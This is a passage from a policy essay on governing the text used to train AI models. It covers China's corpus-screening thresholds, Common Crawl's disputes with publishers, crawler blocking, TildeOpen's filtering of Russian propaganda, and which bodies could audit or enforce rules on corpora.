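xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. A full disclosure under this law is one of the few ways outsiders might learn whether xAI has trained Grok on the rewritten corpus that Musk announced.

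### China's limits on content

China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require developers to use lawful data sources. A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, added numerical thresholds. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

Under the 2024 document, a developer samples each source before collecting from it and must reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The developer checks again after collection. People then examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, and at least 98% must be free of 31 listed risks. Keyword searches and classifiers must check a further sample of at least 10% of the corpus, with the same pass rate. The risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy, as well as damaging the country's image and undermining the socialist system. The standard is formally a recommendation,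 but companies have good reason to follow it because they must pass a security assessment and register before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

Sampling of this kind measures the general makeup of a corpus well, but it is poor at finding a small campaign. If planted documents make up a share p of the corpus and people read n documents, then:

P(finding at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If such documents make up 0.001% of a corpus, a sample of 4,000 has about a 4% chance of including at least one. Finding one would not make the corpus fail, because up to 2% of the sample is allowed to contain forbidden material. In a corpus the size of Dolma 3, 2% is 63 million documents.

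The 5% rule probably affects models more, since a small part of a website's content can exclude the whole site. A foreign newspaper that often criticises the Chinese government could easily exceed the limit, while state media would not. The screened corpus would then contain a larger share of state media than the Chinese web does. Nobody seems to have measured how much this changes models' answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's favourable answers about China are consistent with such an effect, but post-training could also explain them.

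### Common Crawl's dispute with publishers

In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a registry of every legal opt-out request it had received from site owners. Many users of its data did not know about these requests. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, names the BBC, The Guardian, the Financial Times and Reuters among those listed, and one entry from a trade association covers more than 900 news sites.

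The registry gives developers a list of sites they could remove from older snapshots, but it doesn't require them to. Apertus's developers have shown that such removal is possible by applying sites' recent robots.txt rules to pages that crawlers had copied years earlier.

Two months later, The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl's archive contained millions of articles that publishers normally charge for. PPC Land explains that many news sites send the full article to a browser and then run a script that hides it from people without a subscription. CCBot doesn't run scripts, so it saves the whole text. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, denies that the crawler goes "behind paywalls". His denial is true in the narrow sense that the sites send the text to anyone who requests the page, but the publishers clearly did not mean to give it away.

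Publishers also complained about removals. Common Crawl told some of them that it had removed 50%, then 70%, then 80% of their articles, although its archive format does not allow deletion. For more than 1,000 domains, its public search tool wrongly reported that some crawls contained no pages. According to Tobitt, Skrenta replied that nobody at Common Crawl had ever claimed the removals were complete.

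In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for large US publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected articles and delete the ones it has. Its lawyers argue that publishers should not have to opt out. The legal risk has since spread to other intermediaries. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* describes a suit by The New York Times and several regional newspapers against Brave, a browser and search company they accuse of selling scraped news to AI developers. If the newspapers win, publishers may well bring similar claims against the makers of derived corpora.

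Baack had proposed a milder change, that Common Crawl require users of its data to credit it. This would help outsiders find out which models depend on the archive. Skrenta refused, telling The Atlantic, "We can't police that whole thing."

### Blocking, payment and stated preferences

Many publishers block AI crawlers because they get little in return. PPC Land, citing Cloudflare figures, reports that in July 2025 Anthropic crawled 38,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, and OpenAI crawled 1,091.

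Cloudflare's default block stays in place unless a site's owner changes the setting. Since July 2025 the company has also let owners choose, for each crawler, whether to give free access, charge per page or block it. Commercial developers might pay, but Common Crawl gives its data away, and at a tenth of a cent per page its November crawl alone would have cost $2.2 million.

Licensing also favours rich developers. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's five-year agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million, a price few open projects could pay. Under the EU form, licensed news is among the least visible parts of a corpus.

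Blocking can harm archives that have nothing to do with AI. Karl Bode reports in Techdirt that more than 340 local news sites in the US now limit the Internet Archive's access to their stories. Larger publishers had already done the same because they feared AI companies would copy their stories from the archive.

A site owner who wants to allow some uses and refuse others has few good tools. A robots.txt file names crawlers, so the owner has to know what each crawler is for. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group called AIPREF whose draft standards would let an owner state, for example, that search engines may use a page but AI developers may not train on it. Common Crawl's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the organisation took part in the discussions this spring.

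Such a preference would have some legal weight in the EU, where copyright owners can refuse commercial data mining if they do so in machine-readable form. Elsewhere it would mostly be a request. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Tori Noble objects that some companies are trying to write their business models into the IETF's standards, and warns that journalists, researchers and archivists also depend on automated access.

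All these measures help owners withhold their own text, but they do nothing about a false page whose owner wants crawlers to copy it.

### TildeOpen's propaganda filter

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, filtered out such pages. *TildeOpen LLM*, from March 2026, describes an open model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. Its developers took most of the text from public corpora, including CulturaX and FineWeb-2.

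The developers say they treated Russian text differently because Russian web pages about the war in Ukraine and LGBT rights are likely to be one-sided, since the law suppresses other views. Since 2022, people in Russia have faced up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war, and a law from December of that year effectively bans any departure from the state's position on LGBT rights. The developers also cite NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated Pravda's claims in a third of answers, but this is weaker support because at least some of those answers came from web searches.

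The developers first removed blacklisted domains from the text in every language, including the Pravda network and Russian outlets under EU sanctions. They call removing the sanctioned outlets a legal obligation, but the sanctions ban broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, and it is less clear that they ban training on it. The remaining Russian text contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the developers used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by shared words, and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, and the final corpus still had 77.5 billion tokens of Russian.

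A filter that works by subject can't distinguish a Kremlin article about the war from one by an exiled Russian journalist who opposes it, so it probably removed both, along with a lot of ordinary history. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost some cultural nuance, for instance from forums. They seem to expect text in other languages to supply a wider range of views on these subjects. That might not work well for people who ask in Russian, because Waight and colleagues found that training text has the most influence on answers in the same language.

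Nobody knows whether the filter changed the model's answers. The developers did not train an unfiltered version for comparison, because a full training run took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. They also did not test for political bias, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Training two much smaller models, one with the deleted documents and one without, would be enough for a first test.

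### The power to correct and the power to censor

Tilde and China's regulators want opposite things, but they use similar tools, including keywords, automatic sorting and rules about sources. Anyone who can remove false claims from a corpus can remove true but unwelcome ones in the same way. This kind of censorship would also be unusually hard to notice, because a chatbot gives a fluent answer whether or not anything was removed, whereas people who find a website blocked know that something is missing.

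Defenders of filtering can reply that no corpus is neutral. The Russian state had already removed much of the opposing text before Tilde's developers started, and Dolma 3's classifier favours some kinds of writing over others without political intent. I think they are right, but their point is a better argument for examining all filters than for adding political ones.

Publishing the criteria helps people criticise a filter, and Tilde deserves credit for describing its own. But publication doesn't make the criteria fair, since China publishes its list of risks too. Developers should also release the addresses of the pages they deleted, where the law allows it. Critics could then check how many of the authors were exiled journalists or history teachers.

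Several corpora with different filters would protect dissent better, because a developer who disliked one could use another. This is realistic for English, although many open developers now rely on Nvidia's choices. Turkmen and Uyghur may not have enough text for even one good corpus.

Outside audits could show what a filter does to a model's answers. An auditor could ask models trained with and without the filter about settled facts, such as whether Russia had captured a particular town by a particular date, and separately about matters of opinion. More accurate answers on the facts would support the filter's supporters, while answers that only became less favourable to one government would support its critics. But a government that wanted a particular result could appoint an auditor who agreed with it.

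The objection seems strong against filters that delete whole subjects and much weaker against those that remove documented fabrications or copies of known state scripts. Narrow filters will miss more propaganda, but that seems worth accepting to keep dissidents' arguments in the corpus.

### Who could enforce a rule

A rule about the contents of a corpus needs an identifiable person or organisation to apply it, and contents that others can inspect. It should have a measurable effect and an affordable cost, and it will achieve little if people can easily get round it. The table applies these five requirements to the four kinds of organisation that might be responsible.

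| | Known point of control | Visible contents | Measurable effect | Affordable checking | No easy way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl operator | Yes, for open models | Yes | Hardly | For known sites | No |
| Dataset host | Yes | Yes | Yes, with small models | For known text | No |
| Developer | Yes | Only if it publishes its data | Yes | Yes, for its own staff | Largely |
| State | Yes, in its own market | Only what developers disclose | Not directly | Barely | No |

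Common Crawl is easy to identify, and anyone can download its archive. But the effect of excluding a site is hard to measure, because later filters might have removed the site's pages anyway. A developer can also bypass an exclusion by using its own crawler or an old snapshot.

A dataset host such as Hugging Face offers nearly final text, so researchers can train small models with and without part of it and compare the models' answers. But hosts can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, as the Books3 takedown showed.

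A developer can meet most of the requirements for its own models. It sees all the text, can run the comparisons and decides what goes into the mix, so outsiders can't easily evade its rules except by planting text that it fails to recognise. But outsiders must trust the developer, particularly when it keeps its corpus secret, and a rule that binds one developer doesn't constrain the others.

States can compel disclosure, but they have few people to check it. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while the AI Accountability Lab lists 126 summaries as either found or missing.

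Under the sampling formula, people checking a corpus by hand need to read about 3/p documents, where p is the planted share, for a 95% chance of finding at least one planted document. If the planted share is 0.001%, that means 300,000 documents, or 5,000 hours at a minute each, which is about three years of work for one person on one corpus. Even then, the reader might not recognise the document as planted. Searching for text already known to be suspect takes far less work because a computer can do it. Waight and colleagues searched for Chinese government scripts this way.

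Some states are also among the publishers most interested in shaping models. A government can't reliably judge a corpus that contains its own propaganda, and a foreign regulator has no power over what that government publishes.

### What each option would have caught

| Option | Would have caught or eased | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A developer's use of Common Crawl or CulturaX, and the largest sites it crawled | State media and planted comments inside those datasets |
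| Signed snapshots | Images that someone swapped after buying an expired domain | A false Wikipedia edit made just before the snapshot |
| Source-aware filtering | Pravda's known domains, and RT's article about Ukrainian laboratories | Most of the Chinese state text, which other sites had copied |
| Audits of closed corpora | The amount of state media in commercial models, and any use of a rewritten corpus for Grok | Small campaigns that nobody has identified |
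| Public funding of shared corpora | The shortage of independent text in small languages | Planted text, unless the project also filtered for it |

Disclosure is the only option that the law in the EU and California already requires. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), a paper by Stanford researchers, compares these rules with nutrition labels and finds that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The EU summaries support that finding, and could become much more useful if the Commission required exact dataset versions, the share of each source in the training mix and a description of quality filters. Even then, the summaries would only help readers work out where to look for a false claim, and readers still couldn't tell from them whether the model had learned it.

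Signed snapshots are cheap and worth having, mainly because they let other people repeat an audit on exactly the same text.

Source-aware filtering works when the publisher is known and publishes under its own name. Finding the Chinese state text on other sites requires searching for the text itself, which researchers could do only because they already had copies of the scripts. Some developers could also label the source of such pages instead of deleting them, though it is uncertain whether a label would make models more sceptical.

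Public money would help languages that have too little independent text, a problem filters can't solve because they only remove text. Governments already pay for part of this work. The EU funds HPLT, a project that builds the multilingual corpora Tilde used, and Apertus and Poland's PLLuM models are public projects. A public corpus could include independent news whose licences open developers can't afford, if publishers agreed to let others download it. Its funders would need to stay out of choosing the text, for the same reasons that a government makes a poor auditor. Closed developers might ignore the corpus, but many would probably use it because good text in small languages is scarce.

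Audits of closed corpora would add the most new information. OpenAI or Anthropic could let an independent group run the search for Chinese state scripts on the company's own computers and publish only the totals, which would reveal no valuable trade secrets. Stan reports that the AI Office can now demand access to frontier models, but testing a model doesn't show what it was trained on. Neither the EU form nor California's law requires a developer to let an auditor search its corpus, and no large closed developer appears to have offered.
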